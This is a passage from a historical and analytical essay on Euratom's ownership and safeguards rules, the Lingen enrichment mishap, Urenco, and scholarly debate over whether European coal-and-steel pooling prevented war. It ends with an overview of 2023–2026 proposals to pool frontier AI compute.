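Article 86 appears to grant the Community the ownership that Monnet's committee asked for in 1956. It makes "special fissile materials" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) the property of the Community, but not ore or natural uranium. The owner of a French or German power station therefore does not own the enriched uranium inside it.

Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material "the unlimited right of use and consumption". The holder must accept inspection, offer what it produces to the Supply Agency and follow the health and safety rules. Otherwise it can burn the fuel and sell the electricity without paying rent or needing the Community's permission to run the reactor.

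The Agency also keeps an account of the value of this material. If a company imports enriched uranium worth 50 million euros, the uranium becomes Community property, and the account records that the Community owes the company 50 million. The Community then leaves the uranium with the company, so the account also records that the company owes the Community 50 million, and the two entries cancel out. If the price later rises to 60 million or falls to 40 million, the company keeps the gain or bears the loss (Article 89). In economic terms, the company owns the uranium, since it can use it and takes the profit and the risk.

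The Community's ownership of fissile material still has two practical effects. The material may leave the Community only through the Agency, and the Commission can withdraw it from a firm that breaks the safeguards rules, although the Community would hardly need to own the material to have either power. Ownership has mattered more in legal argument. In 1978 the Court ruled that member states could join a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material only if Euratom also took part, partly because the loss or theft of the material concerned the Community as its owner.

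The Community does not own military material. Under Article 86 it owns only material subject to safeguards, and the exemption that Adenauer conceded in January 1957 keeps French weapons material out of safeguards. Monnet's committee had been most worried about weapons material.

### How the safeguards work

Safeguards are the most developed of Euratom's powers. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, says that the drafters introduced them mainly so that the six founding members could import American nuclear material. The United States would sell it only if it could be sure that the material stayed in civilian use and could be traced. The second reason she gives is that safeguards would keep West Germany from making nuclear weapons. In 1958 the Americans agreed to let Euratom do its own inspections,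 provided that its system met their standards and they could check how well it worked. Under most of their other agreements at the time, they sent their own inspectors.

Article 77 requires the Commission to make sure that materials are not "diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". The article does not forbid making weapons, so a French plant that declared uranium for weapons would not break it. Promises not to make weapons come from Adenauer's declaration of 1954, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the conditions that suppliers such as the United States attach to their uranium. The Commission must also check that users keep to the suppliers' conditions.

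The system has four steps.

First, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must send the Commission a technical description of it (Article 78). The Commission must also approve the methods that a reprocessing plant uses to separate plutonium from used fuel. This gives it influence over design that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not have.

Second, operators must keep accounts of their nuclear material (Article 79). A plant is divided into areas, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time the operator stops and measures what is there. If an area started the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, received 400 and sent out 380, it should hold 120 tonnes. If the operator can find only 119.9, someone has to explain the missing 100 kilograms. Small differences are normal, because nobody can measure large quantities exactly and some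 material sticks to pipes and filters.

Accounting works better in plants where inspectors can count fuel rods than in reprocessing plants, where the plutonium is dissolved in acid and flows through tanks. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. In a plant that separates eight tonnes a year, an error of 0.1 per cent could hide that amount, so inspectors also use cameras and seals and spend much more time on site.

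Third, the Commission sends inspectors (Article 81). It must consult a government only before an inspector's first visit to its country. Inspectors then have access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with the material. National officials may accompany them but may not delay them. If they are refused entry, the President of the European Court decides within three days whether to order the inspection. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. These rights are stronger than those of the High Authority's inspectors.

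The first inspectors began work in 1960. By 2016 there were more than 130, who made 1,167 inspections that year, nearly a tenth of them unannounced. Mildenstein counts 82 inspections with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021. The pandemic and Britain's departure at the end of 2020 probably explain part of the fall. Most visits are planned so that the operator can have the material ready for measuring, and removing fuel secretly from a power reactor is difficult in any case.

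The last step is punishment. The Commission can order a government to end an infringement and, if the government does not comply, take it straight to the Court. It can also punish firms directly under Article 83. The sanctions, from mildest to most severe, are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators, and the withdrawal of nuclear material. They do not include fines. Mildenstein lists eight cases between 1990 and 2006, with four in Britain, two in Spain and one each in France and Germany. Seven ended with a warning and one with outside administrators.

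The defence exemption applies only while material is being "specially processed" for defence or is in a military establishment after such processing. A civil reactor in France and its fuel are therefore inspected like those in Belgium. But the French government decides what it needs for defence, and inspectors have no right to follow the material once that processing begins. In 2005, in a case about a small training reactor that the British navy had run at Greenwich, the Court confirmed that the treaty did not apply to military uses at all.

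Mildenstein also mentions that, in every country, Euratom's inspectors compare operators' declarations with what they find but do not routinely take air, water or soil samples that could reveal an undeclared plant. The system is good at detecting when known material goes missing, but it is not designed to find a secret programme.

The Commission replaced the detailed rules in July 2025. The new regulation requires more information about sensitive material and less about the rest, and extends reporting to firms that dismantle old plants or dispose of waste.

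### The Lingen fuel plant

The only case of outside administration involved Advanced Nuclear Fuels, an American-owned company that made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. According to *Commission Decision 90/413/Euratom* (1990), workers removed one box of uranium pellets from a pallet of containers on 8 May 1990 and mistakenly left the pallet outside, close to where the plant kept its empty containers. Three boxes holding about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium were still inside.

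Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto an ordinary lorry with 72 empty containers bound for the parent company in Richland, Washington. He saw the radioactivity labels, assumed someone had forgotten to remove them, and replaced them with labels for empty containers. The uranium went by road to Luxembourg and by air to Seattle, and reached Richland on 15 May. Staff there found it in a routine radiation check and told Lingen the same day. The seals showed that nobody had taken anything out. Lingen reported the mistake to the Commission on 16 May.

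The Commission accepted that the export was an accident, and a full count of the plant's uranium matched the books to within about 0.1 per cent of the stock. It still decided that a warning was too mild, because the company had exported nuclear material without notice and without recording it, so for a week the Commission could not have known where it was. The decision also stressed that the uranium could easily be enriched further to a level of strategic value. This was a little overstated, since the boxes held about five kilograms of uranium-235 and the IAEA's threshold for concern with low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms.

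Lingen's trade with America better explains the severity. In April 1990 its parent company had applied for a licence to export 62 tonnes of enriched uranium. In *Application for an export license introduced by Advanced Nuclear Fuels Corporation*, the Euratom Supply Agency certified to the US Department of Energy that a 1960 agreement between Euratom and the United States would cover the material. American officials relied on such assurances instead of sending inspectors, and the assurances meant little if a European plant could lose track of three boxes.

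On 15 August the German government gave the consent the treaty required, and the administrators worked from 21 August to 21 December. They could see any document and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on safeguards. They had to correct the plant's internal rules and make sure people followed them. The company sued, arguing that the infringement was already over. In 1993 the Court upheld the sanction, so the Commission can punish past breaches as well as continuing ones.

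The High Authority never took over a steelworks in this way. The Euratom takeover happened in western Germany, in the months just before and after reunification. The German government cooperated, but it had little reason to defend the company. The Commission has never tested the power against a plant that a large state considered important to its security.

### The agreement with Vienna

Euratom's safeguards became a problem when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. The Soviet Union did not trust a group of western European states to inspect West Germany, and called the arrangement self-inspection. The non-nuclear members of Euratom did not want a second set of inspectors in their plants when French plants did not have to accept one. They feared industrial spying and extra costs, and delayed ratifying the treaty until they had acceptable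 terms.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA jointly. Euratom and seven of its non-nuclear members signed one in 1973, and it came into force in 1977. Operators still report to the Commission, which passes their accounts to the IAEA. The IAEA makes its own checks, often during Euratom's inspections, and does not have to accept Euratom's conclusions. The two bodies later agreed to share equipment and divide the work to avoid duplication. All 26 EU members other than France are now parties to the agreement.

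France stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, but had already made a separate agreement that allowed the IAEA to inspect some of its civil plants. Euratom inspects all of them, which is still the main difference in coverage between the two. Euratom therefore applies controls to the civil plants of a nuclear-armed state, whereas the usual complaint about nuclear controls is that such states are exempt.

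| | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| French civil plants | All | Those that the IAEA chooses from a French list |
| Uranium ore | Covered | Covered only after processing |
| Legal basis | Law that applies directly to firms | Agreements with states |
| Refused inspection | Court order within three days | Report to the IAEA's board and possibly the UN Security Council |
| Punishment of firms | Yes | No |
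| Search for undeclared activity | Not routine | Yes, with wider access since 2004 |

Mildenstein concludes that the Euratom system is more effective at enforcement because disputes go to a court. That seems right for an operator who makes mistakes or cheats in a small way. The court would matter less if a government had decided to build a bomb, since that government would also have to enforce the court's order. In that case the IAEA's search for secret plants would be more useful.

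### Urenco

France had wanted Euratom to build an enrichment plant in 1956, but it never became a Community project. Instead, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to enrich uranium together. Their company, Urenco, used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly heavier uranium-238 from uranium-235. Centrifuge plants need a small fraction of the electricity used by the older American and French method.

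The Almelo treaty was a simpler arrangement than Euratom. The three governments supervise the company through a joint committee, which must decide unanimously who may receive the technology and to whom the company may sell. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and German electricity companies own the remaining third. The governments promised not to use the venture to produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and accepted Euratom and IAEA safeguards on the plants.

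Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had several reasons to keep their centrifuge project outside Euratom. Britain did not join the Community until 1973. The centrifuge designs were secret, and three governments could keep secrets more easily than a Commission with a duty to spread information. Each country had also been developing its own machine and could see the others as equals, while France was committed to the older enrichment method. A shared plant also let West Germany get enrichment without frightening its neighbours. The first machines ran at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, and the German plant, at Gronau, did not open until 1985.

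France responded in 1973 by founding Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and others, and built a large plant in the Rhône valley. The Community then had two competing enrichment groups and owned neither. In 2006 the French company Areva bought half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business, and its new plant uses those centrifuges. Urenco's Dutch and German plants and the French one supply the European enrichment that is now replacing Russia's.

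Urenco's worst failure was the theft of its centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that helped to develop the centrifuges. He copied designs and lists of suppliers, went home in 1975 and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Euratom's accounts would not have revealed the theft, because they tracked nuclear material and no uranium was missing.

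### Why some powers lasted

Euratom's reactor research failed for much the same reason as the High Authority's quotas did in 1959. Governments that could manage alone did not want to share, and France in particular regarded reactors as a national industry. They did pool work that was far from the market and too expensive for any of them alone. Euratom's ownership of fissile material survived because it changed nothing that companies cared about. Its right to control fuel contracts survived because the Court would not let it lapse, and that right became valuable only when the members wanted protection from the same outside supplier.

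Safeguards fared better because several countries needed them, for different reasons. The Americans wanted assurance before they sold uranium. West Germany wanted to buy it and to show its neighbours that its programme was civil. France accepted inspectors in its civil plants because the exemption kept them away from its weapons. No government had to give up a programme or a sale, and the inspectors' demands fell mainly on operators, who had to keep good accounts anyway.

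It is hard to say how much Euratom's safeguards helped keep West Germany from acquiring the bomb. Adenauer had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, American troops and warheads were stationed there, and after 1977 the IAEA would have inspected German plants even if Euratom had not existed. The safeguards mattered most between 1960 and 1977, when no other international body was systematically inspecting German plants, and they made it much harder for any German government to secretly use civil nuclear material for weapons. They would not have revealed joint weapons work on French soil of the kind Strauss had in mind.

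Britain's departure gives some idea of how much the safeguards matter to a member. Britain left Euratom when it left the EU in 2020, although the nuclear industry had asked the government to stay in. Before leaving, it had to train its own inspectors, sign a new agreement with the IAEA and negotiate treaties with the United States, Canada and Australia, whose laws would otherwise have stopped companies from continuing to ship nuclear material. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes the national system that replaced Euratom's. Although Britain had nuclear weapons, experienced regulators and several years to prepare, it set out to copy most of the Euratom system.

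## Did pooling prevent war? What historians and political scientists found

The coal and steel pool never cut French or German heavy industry's output against a government's will, and Euratom left France free to build a nuclear bomb. Yet France and Germany have not fought each other since 1945, and CVCE claims in its history of the Schuman Plan that the plan "made another Franco-German war impossible". Few specialists would go that far. Most have instead studied why six governments agreed to pool the industries. The answer matters because, if France and Germany were already unlikely to fight by 1950, the pool was a result of the peace and did little to cause it.

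### Why the six governments pooled their industries

Haas (1958), in *The Uniting of Europe*, studied parties, unions and trade associations during the pool's first years. He thought integration happened when such groups moved their loyalties, expectations and lobbying towards a new centre. He expected a successful pool to win over the firms and workers who gained from it, who would then ask for more integration. Some German evidence fits this. German businessmen were at first generally readier than union leaders to support the plan, but the union leaders' views had clearly shifted by 1956 and 1957, when researchers interviewed both groups for *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan* (1960).

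People can change their minds about a policy without changing their loyalty, however. Alter and Steinberg looked for the effects Haas expected over the whole fifty years. By the 1980s, European associations of steel producers and workers had real power to bargain in Brussels, much as he had predicted. But they found no constituency for integration as such, only groups for or against particular policies. *The European Coal and Steel Community* (1995), a chapter in a book edited by the economist Barry Eichengreen, goes further and denies any historical basis for the idea that success in one sector set off integration in another.

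German business did push integration forward in 1955, though away from Monnet's method. Moravcsik (2013), in *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*, recounts that Adenauer first wanted another sector pool, for atomic power, conventional energy or transport, with strong central institutions. Business leaders would accept only a customs union for all goods, and Adenauer changed his policy within hours. Haas himself called theories of regional integration obsolescent in the 1970s, after de Gaulle had shown how easily one government could stop the process.

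The economic historian Alan Milward drew on government archives to give a less idealistic explanation in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984). The Monnet Plan, France's postwar programme to modernise industry, depended on coke from the Ruhr, and France was losing the controls that guaranteed its supply. In a line that Moravcsik quotes, Milward concluded that "the Schuman Plan was invented to safeguard the Monnet Plan". He later argued that European integration had rescued the nation state, because governments pooled only what they could no longer manage alone.

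Monnet's memorandum of 3 May 1950 supports Milward's view that France had an economic motive, since it dwells on cheap German steel and the handicap of French industry. It gives less support to an economic explanation of why Monnet wanted a supranational authority. France might have secured its coke through a long-term supply contract with the Ruhr mines, if it had believed that Germany would honour the contract after recovering its sovereignty. Milward's economic explanation therefore still depends on the commitment problem.

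The historian John Gillingham saw the pool as a substitute for a peace treaty, which the victors of 1945 did not conclude with Germany as a whole until 1990. In *Coal, steel, and the rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955*, Gillingham (1991) calls the pool a "treaty settlement" in the chapter on the negotiations and titles the chapter on its first years in operation "The success of a failure". Alter and Steinberg quote his conclusion that the Schuman Plan ended the rival bids to dominate heavy industry that had wrecked every large attempt to reorganise the Continent since 1918. A peace settlement is probably the best description of the pool in 1951, when the combines, the steel ceiling and the Ruhr Authority were all part of one bargain. That description also explains how Gillingham could think the pool's economic effects slight and its political effects large, since a peace treaty can succeed even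 if its technical clauses stop mattering after ten years.

Craig Parsons, a political scientist, thought all these accounts made the outcome look too inevitable. In *A Certain Idea of Europe* (2003) he showed that French politicians, officials and businessmen in similar positions disagreed about Europe, even within the same party or ministry. Some wanted supranational communities, while others preferred looser cooperation or traditional alliances, so their economic or strategic situation could not have settled the matter. Georges Bidault, who was prime minister in May 1950, belonged to the same party as Schuman but favoured an Atlantic council, and by Monnet's account did nothing with the coal and steel plan when he received it. Schuman took it up. The Americans had been pressing France for a German policy since the previous autumn, so some French initiative was likely in 1950. Its supranational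 form, however, seems to have depended on a handful of people.

### Did the Soviet threat cause the pool?

*Europe United* (Rosato, 2010) returned to power politics, arguing that France and West Germany built the communities mainly to balance the Soviet Union, and also each other. In Rosato's account, the western European states could not match Soviet power individually, and they feared that the Americans would leave. Because military strength rested on economic strength, they needed a single regional economy under a central authority. An alliance would not have been efficient enough against such a strong opponent.

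Seven scholars challenged a shorter version of this argument in an exchange of letters in *International Security* (Krotz, Maher and colleagues 2012). Ulrich Krotz and Richard Maher asked why the smaller states of North and Central America had never integrated to balance the United States, and doubted that coal and farm subsidies were a serious answer to Soviet power. Mark Sheetz and Jean-Yves Haine asked why the Six rejected a common army, the form of pooling that would have helped most against the Soviet Union. David McCourt and Andrew Glencross pointed to Britain, which faced the same threat and stayed out.

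Rosato replied that Britain was safer behind the Channel and could leave balancing the Soviet Union to the Six, whose combined economic power roughly equalled the Soviet Union's in the 1950s. Elsewhere in the reply, he put the Soviet advantage over the Six at about two to one, counting military as well as economic power. The two figures measure different things, but his argument holds only if the Six were strong enough to manage without Britain and still weak enough to need a merged economy, which is a narrow range.

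He also argued that France had easier ways to contain Germany than giving up sovereignty, such as a punitive treaty or multinational control of the Ruhr. But France needed its allies' agreement for these options, and by 1950 it had failed to persuade them.

Moravcsik criticizes Rosato's evidence. By his count, 84 per cent of Rosato's empirical chapter on the European Economic Community concerns geopolitics, and the book never mentions Milward's 1984 study. Moravcsik also checked several dozen citations that looked suspicious and judged nearly half to be seriously misrepresented. He is an interested party, since Rosato was attacking his economic explanation, and a check of suspicious citations cannot give the error rate for the whole book. But in his own 1998 study of fifteen cases of a government negotiating over integration, Moravcsik found that geopolitics had an important effect in seven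 and fundamentally changed the outcome in three.

Norrin Ripsman's letter seems to give the most accurate account of the Soviet threat's role, which was to bring about the pool through American policy. The United States wanted to restore German industry because it feared communism, and the French then looked for a way to live with a Germany that Washington was rebuilding. This fits the records of 1950 and 1951 better than the idea that France set out to build an economic bloc against Moscow, although Monnet did fear a war between the superpowers. American pressure explains the timing of the French proposal better than its content, which leaves room for Milward's argument about coke and Parsons's about ideas.

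### Other explanations of the peace

Even a correct account of the pool's origins would not show that it kept the peace, because many other things changed between France and Germany after 1945.

The most obvious other explanation for the peace is the presence of American soldiers. They were in Germany before the pool existed and stayed after it closed, and for most of the Cold War they numbered about a quarter of a million. French governments seem to have trusted them more than any European institution. Ripsman writes that French generals had judged German rearmament necessary since 1948, but that French governments would not agree to it until the autumn of 1954, when they had a firm American and British commitment to keep troops on the Continent. Sheetz and Haine add that the French were worried about the proposed European army partly because its success might have let the Americans leave.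 President Eisenhower thought American troops could go home within four to eight years.

NATO gave the garrison a legal framework and also controlled the new German army. West Germany had no soldiers until the end of 1955. It then put its field forces under NATO command, and it had no general staff of the old kind to plan a war of its own. But NATO membership alone does not stop allies from fighting. Greece and Turkey, both members, came close to full war over Cyprus in 1974, and some of their troops fought on the island.

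Germany was also smaller. In 1939 it had about 69 million people, excluding Austria, and France had about 41 million. In 1950 West Germany had about 50 million and France 42 million. The narrower gap helped make equality between the two believable, and it lasted until 1990, when unification gave Germany some 80 million people against 57 million in France. The Soviet Union broke up a year later, and within a few years most of the American troops had left Europe.

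France and Germany agreed on a common currency in the 1990s. Their relations should have become more dangerous in that decade if the division of Germany, the Soviet threat or a large American garrison had been all that kept them at peace. Sheetz and Haine see the agreement as a French attempt to contain a larger Germany, which would mean that France still had the old worry but now dealt with it through treaties. Rosato answers that the project was older than unification and survived because the 1990s were prosperous. Either way, something other than the Cold War was keeping the peace by then.

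Democracy is one possible explanation for the peace. Established democracies have very rarely fought each other, and West Germany was a democracy from 1949. But France sent its army into the Ruhr in 1923, when both countries had elected governments. Few researchers count this as a war, because Germany did not resist with troops, but it was a hostile act between democracies. Ripsman argues that governments made peace in the early 1950s for strategic reasons, without much public support, and that democracy and European institutions later built that support. The French opinion polls he cites, and one that Sheetz and Haine cite, show that it grew slowly.

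| Date | French opinion of Germany |
|---|---|
| October 1950 | 51% against German units in a European army, 21% in favour |
| Early 1950s | 55% of those with an opinion opposed even "cordial" relations |
| 1954 | 66% of those with an opinion feared German rearmament in any form; another 28% could accept it with safeguards |
| 1956 | Nearly three in four had a bad opinion of West Germany |
| 1964 | 58% had a good opinion, 11% a bad one |
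| 1972 | More than 85% of those with an opinion thought Germany no threat |
| 1989 | 80% favoured German unification within European institutions |

Pollsters asked different questions in different years, so the polls are not one continuous series, but the change between 1956 and 1964 is too large to be an effect of wording. By 1956 the coal and steel market had been open for more than three years, and Germans were still not popular in France. Over the next eight years, the Saar went back to Germany, the general common market began, incomes rose quickly, and de Gaulle and Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship in January 1963. The steel pool may have helped improve French opinion of Germans, but these other changes could also explain it.

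Ripsman doubted whether the pattern would hold elsewhere. In Lehigh University's *Promoting Peace*, he describes western Europe as large and homogeneous in its culture, institutions and religion, and says he wrote a later book to see whether the lessons of France and Germany applied in places like the Middle East. Benjamin Miller, another political scientist, argues that integration succeeds only under certain conditions, in particular where state borders roughly match the nations living within them. France and West Germany met that condition by the late 1950s.

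Nuclear weapons cannot explain much of the first decade of peace between France and West Germany. France first tested a bomb in 1960 and had no bombers ready to deliver one until 1964. After that, a German attack on France would have been suicidal, but by then nobody expected one. American nuclear weapons mattered earlier, mostly because they made the Soviet Union cautious and because West Germany depended on them.

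Finally, coal and steel became less important in war. Between 1950 and 1970, hard coal fell from about 73 to about 29 per cent of West Germany's primary energy, while oil rose from about 5 to about 53 per cent. Armies needed petrol, aircraft, missiles and electronics, and western Europe's oil came from places that no European pool controlled, as the Suez crisis had shown in 1956. Steel was still necessary for tanks and ships, but a state no longer had to hold the Ruhr to be a military power. This removed an old motive for conflict and also most of the pool's ability to restrain anyone. The decline did not become significant until 1958, so it does not explain the peace of the early 1950s, when the Korean War had made steel scarce.

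Peace also extended well beyond the countries that pooled their coal and steel. In an excerpt from his Council on Foreign Relations book *How Enemies Become Friends*, Charles Kupchan describes a zone of stable peace that covers North America as well as Europe. Britain stayed outside the coal and steel treaty until 1973 and Norway never joined, yet neither came near a war with Germany after 1945. Japan and South Korea had no common institutions like Europe's and still quarrel over colonial history and a group of islets, but they have not fought each other since the Second World War. Both have depended on American troops. American protection may have been enough to stop allies of the United States from fighting each other, but reconciliation like that between France and Germany needed something more.

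### Research on trade, production and war

A larger body of research covers whether economic ties make war less likely. None of it tests industrial pools directly, because there have been so few, but it helps narrow down which features of a pool should matter.

Early statistical studies disagreed about whether trade reduces conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of states that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri, using data from 1870 to 1938 and a different measure of dependence, found that closely linked pairs had more disputes. It is also hard to tell whether trade causes peace or the reverse, since firms trade more with countries where they expect peace. Steel trade among the Six, for example, nearly tripled in the pool's first five years, but these countries were already under American protection.

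Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) offers a way to reconcile these results. He argued that the effect of trade on the risk of war depends on whether a state that relies on the trade expects it to continue. He studied great-power conflicts from 1790 to 1991 and judged that commercial expectations played a significant part in roughly three quarters of them. The best-known case is Japan, which attacked in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. Most of his cases are periods of serious rivalry, so they are weaker evidence of how often states accept poor trade prospects without fighting.

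Invented numbers for French steel can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose that a continued supply of Ruhr coke is worth 10 to France and losing it is worth −30. If France thinks supplies will continue with probability *p*, relying on trade is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9 this is 9 − 3 = 6, and at *p* = 0.6 it is 6 − 12 = −6. If seizing the mines would be worth −5 overall, France prefers trade at 0.9 and occupation at 0.6. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.625. France is equally dependent on the coke in both cases, and only its expectation of future supply differs. On this view, a pool helps if it makes future supply more certain, above all in a shortage, when the supplier is most tempted to keep the coal.

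Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that when multinational companies spread the stages of production over many countries, no government can easily produce advanced weapons alone, and a conqueror gains little by capturing one stage. He thought this made war among the richest states less attractive, but he did not expect the same effect among poorer ones. His argument responds to Peter Liberman's earlier finding that conquest can be profitable. Nazi Germany was ruthless enough to take more than a third of French output at the height of the occupation.

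Monnet's pool did little of what Brooks describes. Ownership stayed national, steelworks mostly sold at home, and each country kept nearly every stage of production within its borders. A pool that changes prices but leaves complete national industries in place should affect countries' ability to fight much less than ordinary supply chains have since the 1980s. Companies built those chains to lower costs, without any treaty aimed at preventing war.

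Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) statistically analyzed military disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. He found that open financial markets, economic development and similar foreign policies were associated with fewer disputes, and that democracy had no clear effect once he accounted for them. One reason he gave is that investors withdraw their money when a government makes threats, so threats it maintains despite the losses are more believable and help the other side judge when to compromise. Allan Dafoe reexamined the analysis in 2011 and attributed the disappearance of democracy's effect largely to how Gartzke had handled missing data and statistical controls.

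Even if Gartzke is right about finance, his explanation applies only weakly to the years that matter here, because the main western European currencies became freely convertible for trade only at the end of 1958 and France kept capital controls until about 1990. The coal and steel pool did not open financial markets. Development fits better, since the Six grew rich very quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, though the pool contributed little to that growth.

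### The five arguments against the record

The claim that neither state could arm without the other's industry has the least support. The pool hardly changed who produced what, France came to need less Ruhr coke, and the High Authority had no say in what went into the tanks of West Germany's new army.

Nobody can really test the early-warning argument, because neither side was preparing an attack. The High Authority collected investment plans and output figures that no outsider had seen before, which may have prevented rumours. But NATO headquarters and the Allied troops in Germany were far better placed to gather military intelligence. The High Authority also failed to make steel firms keep to their published prices, which shows that information alone achieves little.

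Equal access worked better, in that Ruhr mines stopped openly charging foreigners more and French steelmakers could expect the rule to last. By Copeland's reasoning, this should have reduced any French wish to control the Ruhr, and French policy on the Saar suggests that it did. In October 1955 the Saarlanders rejected a plan to put their territory under a European statute by about two to one, and France let it rejoin West Germany in 1957. France asked for compensation, including some of the coal and a canal on the Moselle. Ten years earlier it had treated the Saar mines as a vital interest, but now that Saar coal and steel were inside the common market, losing the territory no longer meant losing access to them. The effect on Germany was much smaller, since German steelmakers did not need Lorraine's ore.

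Binding Germany before it recovered worked, but indirectly. The rules meant to bind the Ruhr did not hold, as steel output passed every old limit and the combines re-formed. Yet West Germany never tried to leave, and it had strong reasons to stay, including export markets, American protection and hopes of unification that depended on Western goodwill. McCourt and Glencross describe the pool as Germany's way of regaining sovereignty by binding itself. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, Germany stayed in the pool because of the larger total and what it would lose by leaving, and the treaty supplied only part of either.

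Integration spread to other sectors, but hardly by the route Haas had in mind. The attempt to extend the pool to armies failed, the atomic energy pool mostly disappointed, and the general common market succeeded after business leaders and ministers had turned away from sector pools. The Assembly, the Court and the habit of constant negotiation did carry over. The best evidence that people stopped seeing each other as enemies, as hoped, is the 1964 poll, but it came after twelve years of joint institutions and could as easily reflect de Gaulle's visits to Germany or a decade of rising wages.

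### Would there have been a war without the pool?

Pooling almost certainly did not prevent a war in the 1950s. West Germany had no army until late 1955 and only a half-built one for some years after that, and American, British and French troops were stationed on its territory. France was fighting in Indochina and then Algeria, and could not have attacked a country with so many American soldiers in it. As far as historians have found, neither government planned a war against the other.

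Events also provided a few rough tests of whether the pool was preventing war. The French National Assembly rejected the European army in 1954, and France and Germany settled German rearmament without it within four months. The High Authority lost its most important vote in 1959 and ceased to be a separate body in 1967. The coal and steel treaty ended in 2002 without reviving concern about the Ruhr. One would not expect these outcomes if the pool had been preventing war, although by the later dates the European Union had taken over any restraining role the pool might have had.

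A more serious counterfactual is a war in the 1960s. If the talks of 1950 and 1951 had failed, France would have gone on resisting German steel while the Americans raised the limits on it anyway, and Germany would have recovered with a new grievance against France. An American government tired of both countries might have withdrawn its troops, as Eisenhower hoped to do. Dinan (2014), in *Europe Recast*, notes that between the wars western Europe faced no serious Soviet threat and the United States stood aloof. France and Germany had a steel cartel then and, for several years, friendly foreign ministers, but neither the cartel nor the friendship survived the depression. War in the 1960s would still have required several more things to go wrong, including the collapse of German democracy.

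Two kinds of evidence would help historians judge whether the pool prevented war. Records of what French and German officials expected to do if the talks broke down would show how likely the alternatives were. American papers might show whether a French refusal would have changed the plan to station more troops in Europe, which Truman announced in September 1950 because of Korea. If the troops would have come without the Schuman Plan, the pool added little to physical security. The available evidence points that way, since Washington was pressing for German divisions and an end to the steel limits while the Six were still negotiating.

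A good reply to these criticisms is that when Schuman proposed the pool in May 1950, nobody knew that the Americans would stay, that West German democracy would last or that coal would soon be in surplus. Germany had invaded France ten years earlier, and the West German state was a year old and politically untried. French ministers had to decide whether to let German industry recover, and the pool gave them a reason to allow it. On this view, the pool's achievement was reassurance, which had value even though the guarantee was never needed. Alter and Steinberg, who think the pool mostly failed by its own rules, accept that the assurance about Germany remained politically important.

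The reply should be judged by whether the French were in fact reassured. They were reassured about steel. Before 1950 France had fought over every million tonnes of German output, but when West German output later rose far above the last Allied ceiling, no French government seriously tried to bring a ceiling back. The French were not reassured about German soldiers. In 1954 two thirds of those with an opinion still feared any German rearmament, and that December Mendès France, who had just accepted a German army, let secret work on an atomic weapon begin. According to a general who was involved, he wanted the bomb to be the main difference between France and Germany.

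## Proposals to pool frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these systems by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the system performs well. Compute means the chips and data centres that companies need both for training and for running finished models, which is called inference. Unlike coal, weights can be copied, so a company can share them and go on using them.

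Most proposals for pooling AI therefore start with compute. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) argued that governments can find and count chips far more easily than data or algorithms, and that systems trained with more compute are usually more capable. Most of the chips are also in very few countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that counts the chips in known data centres. As of October 2025, Epoch AI had found the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. Its count misses many data centres, so the proportions are more reliable than the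 totals.

People who design international institutions for AI seldom start from the Coal and Steel Community. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents they usually cite, which include CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), the civil aviation organisation, the climate change panel and arms control treaties, but not the Community. Of the four proposals in the table, only the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy of 2026 is modelled on the Community. The others, such as *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), resemble it in some ways but cite different models or none.

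| Proposal | What it would pool | Members | Who would decide | Precedents cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Most frontier compute | Willing states first, then the United States and China | An executive like the High Authority; a large minority of states could halt work | The Coal and Steel Community; CERN and Intelsat for a first coalition |
| Goldstein and Salib | Researchers, know-how, government money, a base model | The United States and China | Not specified | None |
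| Hausenloy and colleagues | All advanced AI research | Any state | Not specified | CERN, the ITER fusion project, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Compute, researchers and data | Middle powers | Appointed managers, with oversight by member states | CERN, Airbus, ITER, Intelsat, the Human Genome Project |

### A High Authority for compute

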